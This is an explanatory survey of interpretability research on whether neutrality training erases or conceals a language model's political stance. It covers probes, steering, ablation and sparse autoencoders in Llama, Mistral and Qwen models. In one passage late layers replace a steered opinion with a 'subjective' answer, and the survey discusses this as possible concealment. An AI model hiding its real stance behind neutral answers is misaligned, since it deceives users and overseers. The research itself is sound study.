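# Does neutrality training remove a language model's political stance or hide it?

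## What a hidden stance would be, and how researchers look for one

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers who turn such a model into a chat assistant usually want it to present the arguments on each side of contested political questions evenly, without taking a side. Researchers do not yet know whether this training changes what a model computes about politics or only what it writes. To investigate, they record the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, look for political patterns among them, and alter them to see whether the answer changes. These methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. They require access to the weights, so most of the research uses small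 models that anyone can download.

One of these is Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights that comes in a base version and an instruct version. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave both versions the unfinished sentence "Abortion access in America should be". The base version continued with "a right, not a privilege", then wrote that many women do not have that right in practice and that 87 percent of American counties have no abortion provider. The instruct version wrote that the topic was complex and sensitive and that it would give a neutral summary, then began to list the arguments on either side.

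The instruct model's text is clearly not advocacy, but we can't tell from the text whether training removed whatever produced the base model's advocacy or left it in place and taught the network to write something else.

### From base model to instruct model

Both versions share the same pre-training, in which developers adjust the network's weights until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues documents and has not been trained to answer users. If it is given the opening of an opinion piece, it continues the piece, and the opinion varies with the opening. The same base model that argued for abortion access completed "Medicare for All would", about a proposal for universal public health insurance, by predicting a disaster for the American people. Its sentence about abortion is therefore weak evidence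 of a left-wing opinion that later training might have hidden. More likely, the phrase "abortion access" is common among people who favour it, and the model continued the text as they would.

Alignment training is all the training after this point that shapes how a model answers. As Tam describes it, Meta aligned Llama 3.1 through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best) and direct preference optimisation (making the preferred answer in a pair more probable relative to the other). Meta used no reinforcement learning. The result is the instruct model, which is the same network with different weight values. Only alignment training separates the two versions, so comparing their internals isolates what that training did.

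Inside either version, a prompt becomes a row of tokens, and each token becomes a list of 4,096 numbers. Thirty-two layers then revise every list in turn. The list as it stands at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the revision as a sum:

activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

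Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms the information gathered at each token. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process. Each layer adds to a running total, so a contribution from layer 10 is normally still present at layer 30. But it can be present without affecting which token the model picks, so a political pattern inside a model is a separate finding from a political slant in its answers.

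### Three things that "the model encodes a stance" can mean

The phrase may refer to political knowledge, the ability to tell left-wing from right-wing text and to produce either. A balanced answer depends on this ability, so training that erased every political distinction would leave the model unable to give one. To write the list that the instruct model began, a network has to distinguish the arguments of supporters of abortion access from those of opponents, and its activations have to differ between the two sides' paragraphs, or it would mix them up. A classifier that finds left and right inside an instruct model has therefore found something that both balanced and partisan writing require. This knowledge still leaves room for a slant. Tam points out that a model with all the arguments at hand must still lead with rights or with risks, and name particular laws or stay general.

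A second possibility is a representation of the viewpoint of the current text or speaker. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three chat models to write statements as named American lawmakers and predicted each lawmaker's ideology from the models' activations. These predictions reflected the politician named in the prompt and changed with the name.

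Such borrowed viewpoints can be very prominent in the activations. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind took film reviews and added after each one a remark, chosen at random, that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied. They then tested methods that others had proposed for discovering what a model knows, which search its activations for structure without using labels. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, these methods recovered the reviews' sentiment when Alice was absent from the prompt, but when she was present they recovered her opinion and failed on the reviews. The activations still differed by the review's sentiment, but as a smaller division within the two groups that Alice's opinion created. A probe trained on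 correct labels is less likely to pick up the wrong viewpoint in this way, but a political pattern in a model's activations may still belong to a quoted author, a character or the user.

When people speak of a model's hidden opinion, most have in mind a default stance, meaning the side the model itself favours when nobody has asked it to speak for anyone. This idea assumes that the model has a stable self, and researchers disagree about whether it does. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises the view that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a default stance is the assistant character's stance. A rival view is that a fixed, assistant-like core lies beneath every character the model plays.

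*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested the rival view using preferences among tasks rather than politics. The researchers trained a probe on one persona's preferences, applied it to another persona, and controlled for the second persona's own preferences to see what else the predictions resembled. If a fixed assistant lay beneath the personas, what remained should have resembled the assistant's preferences. In all 30 pairings, it more closely resembled those of the persona used for training, with a partial correlation of 0.67. Most of the personas had preferences somewhat like the assistant's, which makes the two influences harder to separate. But the result is a reason to be careful with political probes, since nearly all of them are trained on politicians and may still reflect politicians' views when researchers apply them to the assistant.

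*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes an argument from lie-detection research that a prompt can change what a model treats as true, so a model that contradicts itself across contexts may have adopted different beliefs rather than lied. If political leanings behave the same way, then when a lean appears only under an unusual prompt, the prompt may have created it rather than exposed one already hidden behind the neutral answers.

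### Probes and their scores

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. For party, they collect texts by Republicans and Democrats, run each text through the model, store the activation *h* at one layer, and fit a list of weights *w*, as long as the activation, so that the score

*s* = *h* · *w* = *h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …

comes out high for Republican texts and low for Democratic ones. The model's own weights stay as they are. The list *w* defines a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

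Accuracy, AUC and Cohen's *d* each measure how well such a probe separates the parties. Suppose three Republican texts score 3, 2 and 0, and three Democratic texts score 1, −1 and −2. Accuracy is the share of texts that fall on the correct side of a cut-off. It is four out of six with a cut-off of 0.5, and five out of six with a cut-off of 1.5. AUC ("area under the curve") needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random Republican text scores above a random Democratic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Here the Republican text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Cohen's *d* is the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The averages here are 1.67 and −0.67, and each group has a standard deviation of 1.53, so *d* is also about 1.53.

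*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), an earlier study of the instruct model alone, reports such figures for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18, the probe reached an AUC of 0.935 in cross-validation, which scores a probe on texts it did not see in training, and the two parties' scores lay 1.94 standard deviations apart. But when Tam asked the model directly for each author's party, it was right only 64.4 percent of the time. Tam attributes this to the many tweets that carry no partisan cue, such as holiday greetings. A classifier has to guess the party for such a tweet, whereas in the pairwise comparison that AUC measures, the tweet scores near the middle and still falls on the correct side of most tweets from the other party.

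This accounts for part of the gap at most. An AUC of 0.935 implies that the probe, at its best cut-off, classifies at least 82 percent of texts correctly when both parties are weighted equally. The rest of the gap is between what a trained classifier can extract and what the model writes when asked. Tam concludes that the model encodes more partisan signal than its answers show. But some of the probe's accuracy also comes from its labels. A model may represent topics and tones without connecting them to party, and the probe can learn that connection from its well over a hundred thousand labelled examples.

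So a high score shows that the model contains information about party that a simple classifier can extract. Later layers may still ignore that information, so the score does not show that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this among the method's main limitations, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats probes as detecting correlation rather than cause.

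A good score also doesn't prove that the probe detects the intended property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a test on artificial text with representations that did not contain the concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50 percent, as it should. As the experimenters strengthened the correlation, accuracy rose because the probe had learned to use the correlated feature. A probe for party could easily use subject matter or style in the same way, and Tam acknowledges that her direction is whatever separates the two parties' tweets. Careful studies add control tasks for this reason. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to find it, as Barez and colleagues note.

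### Steering and ablation, with numbers

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations while the model is writing. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. The direction may come from a probe, or from subtracting the average activation over one set of texts from the average over another. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction and leaves everything else alone. For a direction *w* of length 1 the two operations are

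steering: *h* becomes *h* + α*w*

ablation: *h* becomes *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

where α is the strength that the researcher chooses. Two numbers are enough to see what happens. Let the direction be *w* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let positive scores stand for Republican text. The activation *h* = (1, 2) then has a score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

| Operation | New activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
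| None | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Ablation: subtract 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0 |
| Steering with α = −3: subtract 3 × (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.4) | −0.8 |

Ablation leaves the part of the activation at right angles to *w*, here (−0.32, 0.24), along with any political information in that part. Steering by −3 lowers the score by exactly 3, from 2.2 to −0.8, before the model writes anything. Steering along another direction *v* changes the score by α times *v* · *w*. For example, adding 3 × (1, 0) to the activation raises the score by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

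A shift in the score after steering is therefore only arithmetic, so any evidence about the model has to come from the text it generates. Tam found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 before and after alignment training, as the arithmetic guarantees, but the texts generated after steering were very different.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds one direction for a property that researchers have named in advance. To learn what a direction consists of, or what else an activation contains, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. They do this because a single number in an activation rarely has a single meaning and may respond to several unrelated subjects. A common hypothesis is that models represent more features than an activation has numbers by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

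The autoencoder is a small second network. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned direction per active feature:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + constant

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the number of active features low, through either a penalty or a fixed limit. Tam expanded the 4,096 numbers of Llama 3.1 8B to 32,768 features and allowed 64 to be active at a time. The features have no names, so Tam labeled a feature by reading the thirty tweets that activated it most strongly and judging what they had in common.

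The labels are therefore interpretations, and the decomposition depends on the directions available. The earlier activation, *h* = (1, 2), is 2.2 units of the party direction (0.6, 0.8) plus 0.4 units of the direction at right angles to it, (−0.8, 0.6). If the autoencoder has also learned a third direction, (0.447, 0.894), which is almost exactly the direction of *h*, it can rebuild *h* from about 2.24 units of that feature alone. The party feature then stays at zero, although the score along the party direction is still 2.2. An inactive political feature therefore does not by itself show that the activation has no political component. Barez and colleagues list other known faults, including features that never activate, near-duplicates, and features that have no causal effect on what the model does.

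### From a direction to an opinion

Interventions test whether a direction can affect a model's output, which probes leave open. If adding the direction changes the text consistently, Barez and colleagues count this as evidence of causal influence, but they warn that the addition may change several features at once or produce the expected text through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use. Negative results are harder to interpret, because if the text stays the same after an ablation, the model may never have used the information or may hold a second copy elsewhere. When Tam ablated the party direction in the instruct model, some completions became neutral while others still leaned to one side, so she says that ablation weakens partisan content but does not guarantee neutrality.

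None of this yet identifies a default stance. Suppose that steering an instruct model in the positive direction makes it argue against abortion access, and steering it in the negative direction makes it argue in favour. The direction then affects the output, and the model can argue both sides. But we still don't know which side, if either, it would take by default, because the experimenter chose the side by setting the sign of α.

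Evidence of a default stance has to come from tests that don't push the model toward either side. Researchers could ask neutral questions in many wordings and see whether the answers consistently lean the same way. They could also look for an intervention that makes answers less balanced without pushing them left or right, then count how many lean each way. Even if a clear majority leaned one way, researchers would need to check whether the wording of the questions caused it, since a base model can generate an argument for abortion access after one opening and against public health insurance after another.

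## Reading lawmakers' ideology from a model's attention heads

Kim and colleagues read lawmakers' ideology from the activations of models imitating those lawmakers. They believe they were the first to look for a linear representation of political viewpoint inside language models. They studied Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B Instruct, and Vicuna 7B, a version of Llama 2 that other developers fine-tuned for conversation. Each model has about seven billion weights and had already gone through alignment training.

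### Scores from roll-call votes

Kim and colleagues trained ideology probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. The method, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed, places each lawmaker at a point in a space with few dimensions and gives each vote two points, one for yes and one for no. It assumes that lawmakers usually choose the nearer point, and finds the positions that best fit the whole voting record. Lawmakers who nearly always vote together therefore end up close together, whatever they say in their speeches. Political scientists usually interpret the first dimension as a scale from liberal (−1) to conservative (1), in the American sense.

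The sample was 552 people, made up of the president and the members of the 116th Congress, including those who joined midway. That Congress sat from 2019 to 2021, before the September 2022 cutoff for Llama 2's pre-training data.

### A probe for every attention head

Each layer of these models has 32 attention heads. The heads run in parallel, and each uses its own weights to gather information from other tokens and produces a list of 128 numbers. A model has 32 layers and therefore 1,024 heads. Kim and colleagues trained a separate probe on each head.

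Their prompt asked for a statement by a named politician and supplied the opening of the answer: "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded every head's output at the end of this opening, before the model had written a word of its own. For a head with output *x*, the probe's prediction is *θ* · *x*, and the fitting procedure looks for the list of coefficients *θ* that minimises

Σ (*y* − *θ* · *x*)² + λ(*θ*₁² + *θ*₂² + …)

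where *y* is a lawmaker's actual score and the sum runs over the lawmakers. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large coefficients, with λ setting the balance. Statisticians call this ridge regression. The penalty matters because a probe with 128 coefficients can easily fit accidental patterns in a few hundred examples. Kim and colleagues fitted each probe on half the lawmakers, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

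They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings. It is 1 if the probe ranks the lawmakers in exactly the order of their scores, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B Instruct | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Layer of that head | 15 | 16 | 24 |
| Average prediction of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |

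Many heads in roughly layers 10 to 20 reached about 0.8. In Llama 2, nine of the ten best heads were in layers 14 to 18, which fits a common view that the middle layers of a network handle abstract concepts. Vicuna fits this view less well, since half of its ten best heads were in layer 22 or later.

With 1,024 heads, some will do well by luck. Kim and colleagues therefore shuffled the scores among the lawmakers and retrained the probes, and the correlation dropped to about 0.15. They also replaced each score *y* with sin(10*y*), which scrambles the left-to-right order, and the correlation for the best heads was only about 0.55. Small neural networks did no better overall than the linear probes on the original scores (0.855, 0.838 and 0.872 for the three models). A linear probe therefore captures nearly everything about the score that these methods could extract from a head.

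The probes detect more than party, but knowledge of party alone would produce most of their correlation with lawmakers' ideology scores. Suppose the parties are equal in size and every Democrat scores to the left of every Republican. A probe that identified party perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would reach a rank correlation of 0.75. Under the same assumptions, reaching 0.85 to 0.89 requires a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 within each party.

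### From politicians to news outlets and essays

The prompts contain little apart from a name, and the scores are probably in the pre-training data, so a model might simply have memorised them. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to 400 American news outlets, changing the supplied opening to "[outlet] reported that". They compared the results with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, which has each article judged by at least three analysts, including one each from the left, centre and right.

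The 32 attention heads that best predicted lawmakers' ideology also predicted the news outlets' ratings, with correlations of 0.798 in Llama 2, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. Memorised DW-NOMINATE scores can't explain this, because news outlets don't have them. The models may well have learned each outlet's reputation from their training data, but they represent it along much the same direction as a politician's ideology.

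The direction works less well outside the United States. In Llama 2, the probes predicted the left–right positions of 411 political parties around the world with a correlation of only 0.531. The correlation was high for New Zealand (0.920), Australia (0.916), Canada (0.883) and the United Kingdom (0.845), but weak or negative for some other countries. The probes therefore learned a particular arrangement of political positions from Congress that only some countries share.

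Kim and colleagues also used the probes to monitor what the models wrote. They had the models write essays on issues such as immigration and abortion, applied a probe at every token, and coloured the words by predicted ideology. The probe labelled "immigration can cause problems" conservative, and it labelled both "a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body" and "those who support immigration argue that it can bring many benefits" liberal. The last example shows the probe responding to a view that the sentence attributes to other people. A balanced essay would contain such sentences, so a run of liberal readings could come from a model that is faithfully summarising one side before it turns to the other. Kim and colleagues present these examples as illustrations and leave a systematic evaluation to later work.

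### Steering what the models write

To steer the models, the researchers shifted the outputs of selected attention heads along the directions given by the probes' coefficients. They scaled each shift by a strength α and by how much the head's output normally varies. A negative α steered the model toward liberal text and a positive α toward conservative text. Each essay began with "Regarding [issue], I believe that", which committed the model to a first-person opinion. The models wrote 1,134 short essays, one for each combination of three models, nine issues, seven values of α between −30 and 30, and six choices of how many heads to steer (16 to 96).

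GPT-4o rated each essay's slant on a seven-point scale. To check these ratings, Kim and colleagues recruited three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans, whose average ratings of 21 essays agreed closely with GPT-4o's (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). When they steered 64 or more heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion, and worst on subjects such as free speech and trust in science. Fewer than 40 percent of the texts were coherent when the strength exceeded 30 in either direction.

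Steering affected more than stock phrases about familiar issues. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 2 facts about two events from after its training data ended, a nuclear energy law and a strike by car workers. Steering still shifted the slant of its essays (correlations of 0.479 and 0.470, with 21 essays on each event). Llama 2 supported the nuclear law whether it was steered left or right, but it wrote about greenhouse gases and marginalised communities when steered left, and about energy security and dependence on Russia and China when steered right.

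A further test suggests that a head can predict a lawmaker's ideology without influencing the slant of the model's text. Steering only the heads in Llama 2's first 21 layers along their probes' directions gave a correlation of 0.540 between steering strength and slant. Steering the heads in layers 22 to 32 gave a correlation of −0.022, effectively zero. Yet one of the ten heads that best predict lawmakers' ideology is in layer 26, where a probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.84 with politicians' positions. Perhaps the slant is already determined by that depth, and the late heads still encode the viewpoint but no longer affect the output.

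### Whose stance the probes measure

The lawmaker probes track the ideology of whichever politician the prompt names, which requires only political knowledge from the model. If a model that favours the left by default and one that favours the right both had an excellent knowledge of Congress, they would have to place the same senator at the same point on the scale to imitate the senator well. The probes would therefore score equally well on both models, so the high correlations are not evidence for or against a default stance. They also can't show what alignment training did, because Kim and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after it.

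Two of their other results come closer to measuring the models' own stance, since the prompts didn't name anyone. They asked each model for 90 essays on the nine issues, with instructions such as "Summarize the debate on [topic] in the United States", and averaged the readings of the 96 best heads over all the tokens. The averages were slightly conservative: 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama 2 and 0.048 for Vicuna. But in the steering experiment, GPT-4o rated all three models' unsteered essays as somewhat liberal on average.

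The two results would contradict each other if both measured a default stance. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because a summary of a debate normally covers both sides, while a sentence beginning "I believe that" normally gives one. Kim and colleagues also set the probe's scale using activations at the end of a sentence about a politician, so a reading of zero may not mean neutrality in the middle of an essay. The averages are also small compared with the standard deviation from token to token, which is 0.349 in Llama 2 and 0.649 in Mistral. These readings therefore don't show that the models are secretly conservative.

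The liberal ratings agree with the left-leaning answers that many researchers have obtained with questionnaires. But they are evidence about the models' output, and Kim and colleagues could have collected them without examining the models' internals. The supplied words "I believe that" also made it harder for a model to decline or describe both sides, as a model trained for neutrality normally would.

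### The same direction in other tasks

A direction that changes an essay's tone might not change how a model handles other political tasks. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, trained the same kind of probe on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B (from the Chinese company Alibaba), and steered the models during judging, voting and rewriting tasks.

For the judging task, GPT-4o mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements in the names of 40 members of the House of Representatives, on six issues including abortion, the border wall and military aid to Ukraine. The steered model labeled each statement as leaning liberal or conservative, and Zhang correlated the steering strength with the average label. A negative number in the table means that the further left a model was steered, the more statements it tended to label conservative.

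| Steered model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Zhang's explanation for Llama 2 and Qwen is that steering moves the model's own position, and the model then labels statements relative to that position, much as a moderate statement looks conservative to a reader on the far left. With 32 heads steered, Llama 2 labelled most of the statements conservative at a strength of −30 and nearly all of the same statements liberal at +30.

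Llama 3.1 mostly did the reverse, labeling more statements liberal when Zhang steered it left. Zhang suggests that this model treats its own ideology and a text's bias as the same dimension. A simpler possibility is that adding the liberal direction makes the word "liberal" a more likely answer, whatever the statement says. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Zhang concludes that the direction generalises well to bias detection. That is fair in the sense that steering changed the labels, but the sign of the change differs between models, and in Llama 3.1 and Qwen it also depends on how many heads are steered. Nobody could have predicted from the lawmaker probes which way a new model would go. Each correlation also rests on only seven averages, one for each strength, and it measures how steadily the labels moved rather than how far. (Zhang describes the labels as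 running from −2 for conservative to +2 for liberal, which would reverse the meaning of every sign in the table, but the paper's caption and its chart of Llama 2's labels both support the reading given here.)

Steering changed the models' votes much less. Zhang wrote 40 versions of a question about choosing between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and had each model answer either as a liberal or as a conservative. The paper charts the results without printing the values. When answering as a liberal, every model overwhelmingly chose Biden at every steering strength. When answering as a conservative, Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction, Qwen hardly moved, and Llama 2 became more likely to choose Biden when Zhang steered it to the right.

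Zhang suggests that voting may depend on a different internal dimension, perhaps one connected with demographics or social identity, or that alignment training makes models resist interference on elections. But the task may explain much of the result. Whom a liberal would choose between Biden and Trump is close to a factual question, and the prompt already implies the answer. To change it, steering would have to override an explicit instruction about whom to speak for. The liberal persona's vote may therefore have stayed the same because the prompt had a stronger effect than the steering, in which case the result doesn't show how the model represents votes.

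In the rewriting task, Llama 2 had to make the 240 statements politically neutral, and GPT-5 judged the results. Steering the model left or right shifted its rewrites in that direction. One statement was a call for respect for privacy and for the safety of all students in the debate over transgender rights. Without steering, Llama 2 rewrote it as a call for balance between privacy and inclusion. The model added a "struggle for justice and equality in the face of systemic oppression" when steered left, and when steered right it stressed individual privacy and then became incoherent. Each of these texts followed the words "Here's a neutral version of the text", but Zhang had supplied that opening, so the false label is not evidence that the model was hiding anything.

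Zhang reports a similar imbalance across the experiments. Steering left produced fluent progressive prose, while steering right often damaged the text, and in bias detection steering left had less effect than steering right. The models may lean left by default, which could leave little room to shift them further left and make their text break down when they are steered far to the right. Zhang attributes the imbalance to pre-training and alignment training without testing either. Other explanations also fit the data. For example, the direction may describe liberal speech more accurately than conservative speech, or the models may have seen more fluent progressive writing of this kind. An uneven response to equal steering is some evidence of a model's default stance, but much weaker evidence than a test without steering would provide.

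### One political axis or several

All these experiments place politics on a single left-right scale. That works well for Congress, where members who favour lower taxes also tend to oppose abortion, a pattern that DW-NOMINATE's first dimension summarises. A probe trained on those scores therefore combines the two issues, as does one trained on party labels, such as Tam's for congressional tweets. Its output can't show whether a model's activations resemble those associated with Republicans because of taxes, abortion or both.

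*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, divided the line into four dimensions borrowed from 8values, an online political quiz. The researchers took 970 news headlines on 17 topics from AllSides, a website that rates the political bias of news sources, and had GPT-4o write about 10,000 statements taking opposing positions on each headline. They ran the statements through eight models from the Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen 3 and Mistral families, with one to eight billion weights each.

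| Dimension | Left | Right | Topics | Probe accuracy across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Jobs, taxes, banking | 95–99% |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | World, immigration, foreign policy, politics | 96–99% |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Civil rights, voting rights, guns, abortion, free speech | 85–92% |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Technology, religion, education, culture, LGBTQ | 91–97% |

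The researchers used three methods to find a direction for each dimension and layer. The first subtracts the average activation over right-wing statements from the average over left-wing ones. The second takes the differences within pairs of opposing statements and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. The third trains an ordinary probe to classify statements as left or right. The probes were the most accurate, averaging 92 to 96 percent depending on the model. The difference of averages ranged from 64 to 92 percent, and the direction of greatest variation ranged from 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 84 percent. All these figures come from each model's best layer.

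As with the lawmaker probes, high accuracy here demonstrates political knowledge, since the models were only reading statements that GPT-4o had written to order.

The civil dimension had the lowest probe accuracy in all eight models. This may be partly because it defines liberty as left-wing and authority as right-wing. That definition fits the American debate over abortion but not the one over guns, where conservatives usually appeal to liberty and liberals ask for regulation. Hu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

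The paper's main example plots the activations for all eight concepts at layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, reduced to two dimensions. Statements in favour of markets, which count as right-wing, are mixed in with statements in favour of civil liberty, which count as left-wing. This makes sense because both argue that the state should leave people alone, but a single left–right axis has to give them opposite signs.

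A single left-right axis can give the same score to models with opposing views and to a model with none. If every left-wing position scores −1 and every right-wing position scores +1, a model that favours markets (+1) and civil liberty (−1) averages 0. So does a model that favours economic equality (−1) and strong state authority (+1), and so does a model with no preference on either question. France's National Front, which Hu and colleagues mention, is similarly hard to place, since people call it far right although its economic policies lean left. Such differences may also be why the congressional probes do so badly on the parties of some countries.

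The plot is only weak evidence of how Llama 3 organises these concepts. Hu and colleagues give no measure of the overlap, and groups that overlap in a two-dimensional picture may lie far apart in the other 4,094 dimensions. They also report that in layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality and authority have a similarity of 0.85, although one is left-wing and the other right-wing. By layer 28, the similarity has dropped to −0.17. Any separation between the layers must come from the model, because the method only reads it, though they describe the drop as their method disentangling the concepts. The figures come from the direction of greatest variation, the least accurate of the three methods. In an early layer, that direction may reflect some feature of the wording that has little to do with politics. The chart's legend also lists liberty, progress, authority and tradition,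 but not equality, so it is unclear which pair was compared.

A test on new material gives more direct evidence about whether one axis or several better describes the models. Hu and colleagues trained another probe on left and right alone, ignoring the four dimensions. It did reasonably well on held-out statements of the same kind, but lost accuracy on statements based on the 8values questionnaire and on an AllSides quiz, while the separate probes remained accurate. The separate probes were likely to have some advantage here because the four dimensions come from 8values. Still, the single-axis probe's success on the held-out statements suggests that the models have a general left–right component as well as more specific ones, as do the positive similarities that Hu and colleagues found between some left-wing directions.

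Zhang's position has shifted. The 2025 paper interprets the weak effects on voting as a sign of several partly separate political structures. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis that extends the work to images, emphasises what the tasks have in common. It reports that a direction learned from text about lawmakers also picks up political cues in pictures, and argues that such transfer would point to a single shared dimension linking politicians, parties, positions and visual style. The two conclusions are compatible if models have a broad dimension that many tasks draw on and narrower ones that matter for particular tasks. But they make it hard to speak of a single latent stance. A model could lean left on taxes and right on immigration, or have a stance on only one of them. A researcher who claims that neutrality training hides a stance therefore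 has to specify which questions the stance concerns, and a score on the party axis is not enough to identify them.

Hu and colleagues also describe a case in which a stance seems to be hidden. They asked Mistral 7B whether raising taxes on the rich to provide for the poor would have a positive or negative social impact, and converted the activations at successive layers into the words the model would have written if that layer had been its last. Without steering, the leading candidates were positive. When they steered layers 15 to 25 to the right along the economic direction, the candidates became negative, but in the last two layers "negative" was replaced by "subject", the beginning of an answer such as "This is a subjective question". They conclude that a model's final answer does not always reflect its internal state.

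However, the researchers had produced the negative answer that Mistral's late layers replaced by steering the model. Without steering, Mistral leaned toward approving of the tax. Llama 3 8B, which tended to answer "neutral" when asked for political opinions, behaved in a related way. "Neutral" became stronger when the steering contradicted the opinion in the prompt, and political words appeared when the two agreed. Late layers can therefore turn a one-sided answer into a neutral one, which is the mechanism needed to hide a stance. To show that this mechanism hides the model's own stance, researchers would have to find the same replacement in an unsteered model.

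## Steering Llama 3.1 toward either party

Kim and colleagues trained their probes on voting records and named the politician in every prompt. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam instead trained probes on the text of congressional tweets. She argues that a roll-call score contains no information about how partisans talk, which is what a language model has to reproduce. She then used the direction from these probes to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct toward each party in turn.

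### Finding the party direction

The 190,491 tweets date from September 2016 to February 2023. Tam ran each one through the model and stored the activation of its last token, the only token whose activation can depend on the whole tweet. She then fitted a logistic regression probe at each of the 32 layers to estimate the probability that the author is a Republican.

In the first five layers the probes' AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70, which Tam attributes to surface vocabulary. It climbed to 0.89 by layer 13, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and rose slowly to about 0.945 near the end of the network. From layer 14 onward, probes fitted to different parts of the data pointed in nearly the same direction.

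Tam chose to intervene at layer 18 as a practical compromise. The last layer had the highest AUC, but no later layers could build on a change made there before the model chose the next token. At layer 14, the representation had only begun to stabilize. Tam did not test whether steering works better at other layers. Kim and colleagues found that late attention heads predict ideology well but hardly affect the text, which gives some support for avoiding the deepest layers.

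Her results at layer 18 look inconsistent at first:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Trained probe, all tweets | AUC 0.945 |
| Trained probe, cross-validated | AUC 0.935 |
| Difference between the parties' average activations | AUC 0.715 |
| Asking the model for the author's party | 64.4% correct |

The first figure is higher because it includes tweets that the probe saw in training. Even 0.935 may be slightly too high. Tam doesn't report keeping each member's tweets together when she split the data, so a probe could score somewhat higher by recognising an author's habits. The model's own answers were less accurate partly because many tweets carry no partisan cue.

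The gap between 0.935 and 0.715 is more interesting because both methods use a single direction in the same activations. To see how it can arise, suppose each activation consists of two numbers, where the first is party plus subject and the second is subject alone. Party is 1 for a Republican and −1 for a Democrat, and the three subjects have the values −3, 0 and 3.

| Subject | Republican tweet | Democratic tweet |
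|---|---|---|
| −3 | (−2, −3) | (−4, −3) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 3) | (2, 3) |

The parties' averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference between them is only in the first number. The Republican tweet has the higher first number in six of the nine possible pairs, an AUC of 0.67, because a tweet's subject affects that number more than its party does. A trained probe can learn to subtract the second number from the first, which gives 1 for every Republican tweet and −1 for every Democratic one, and an AUC of 1.

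Tam concludes from the gap that the model represents party along several dimensions. That may be true, but in this example a single direction separates the parties perfectly and the difference of averages still does badly. The gap shows that information about party is mixed with other properties that vary widely from tweet to tweet.

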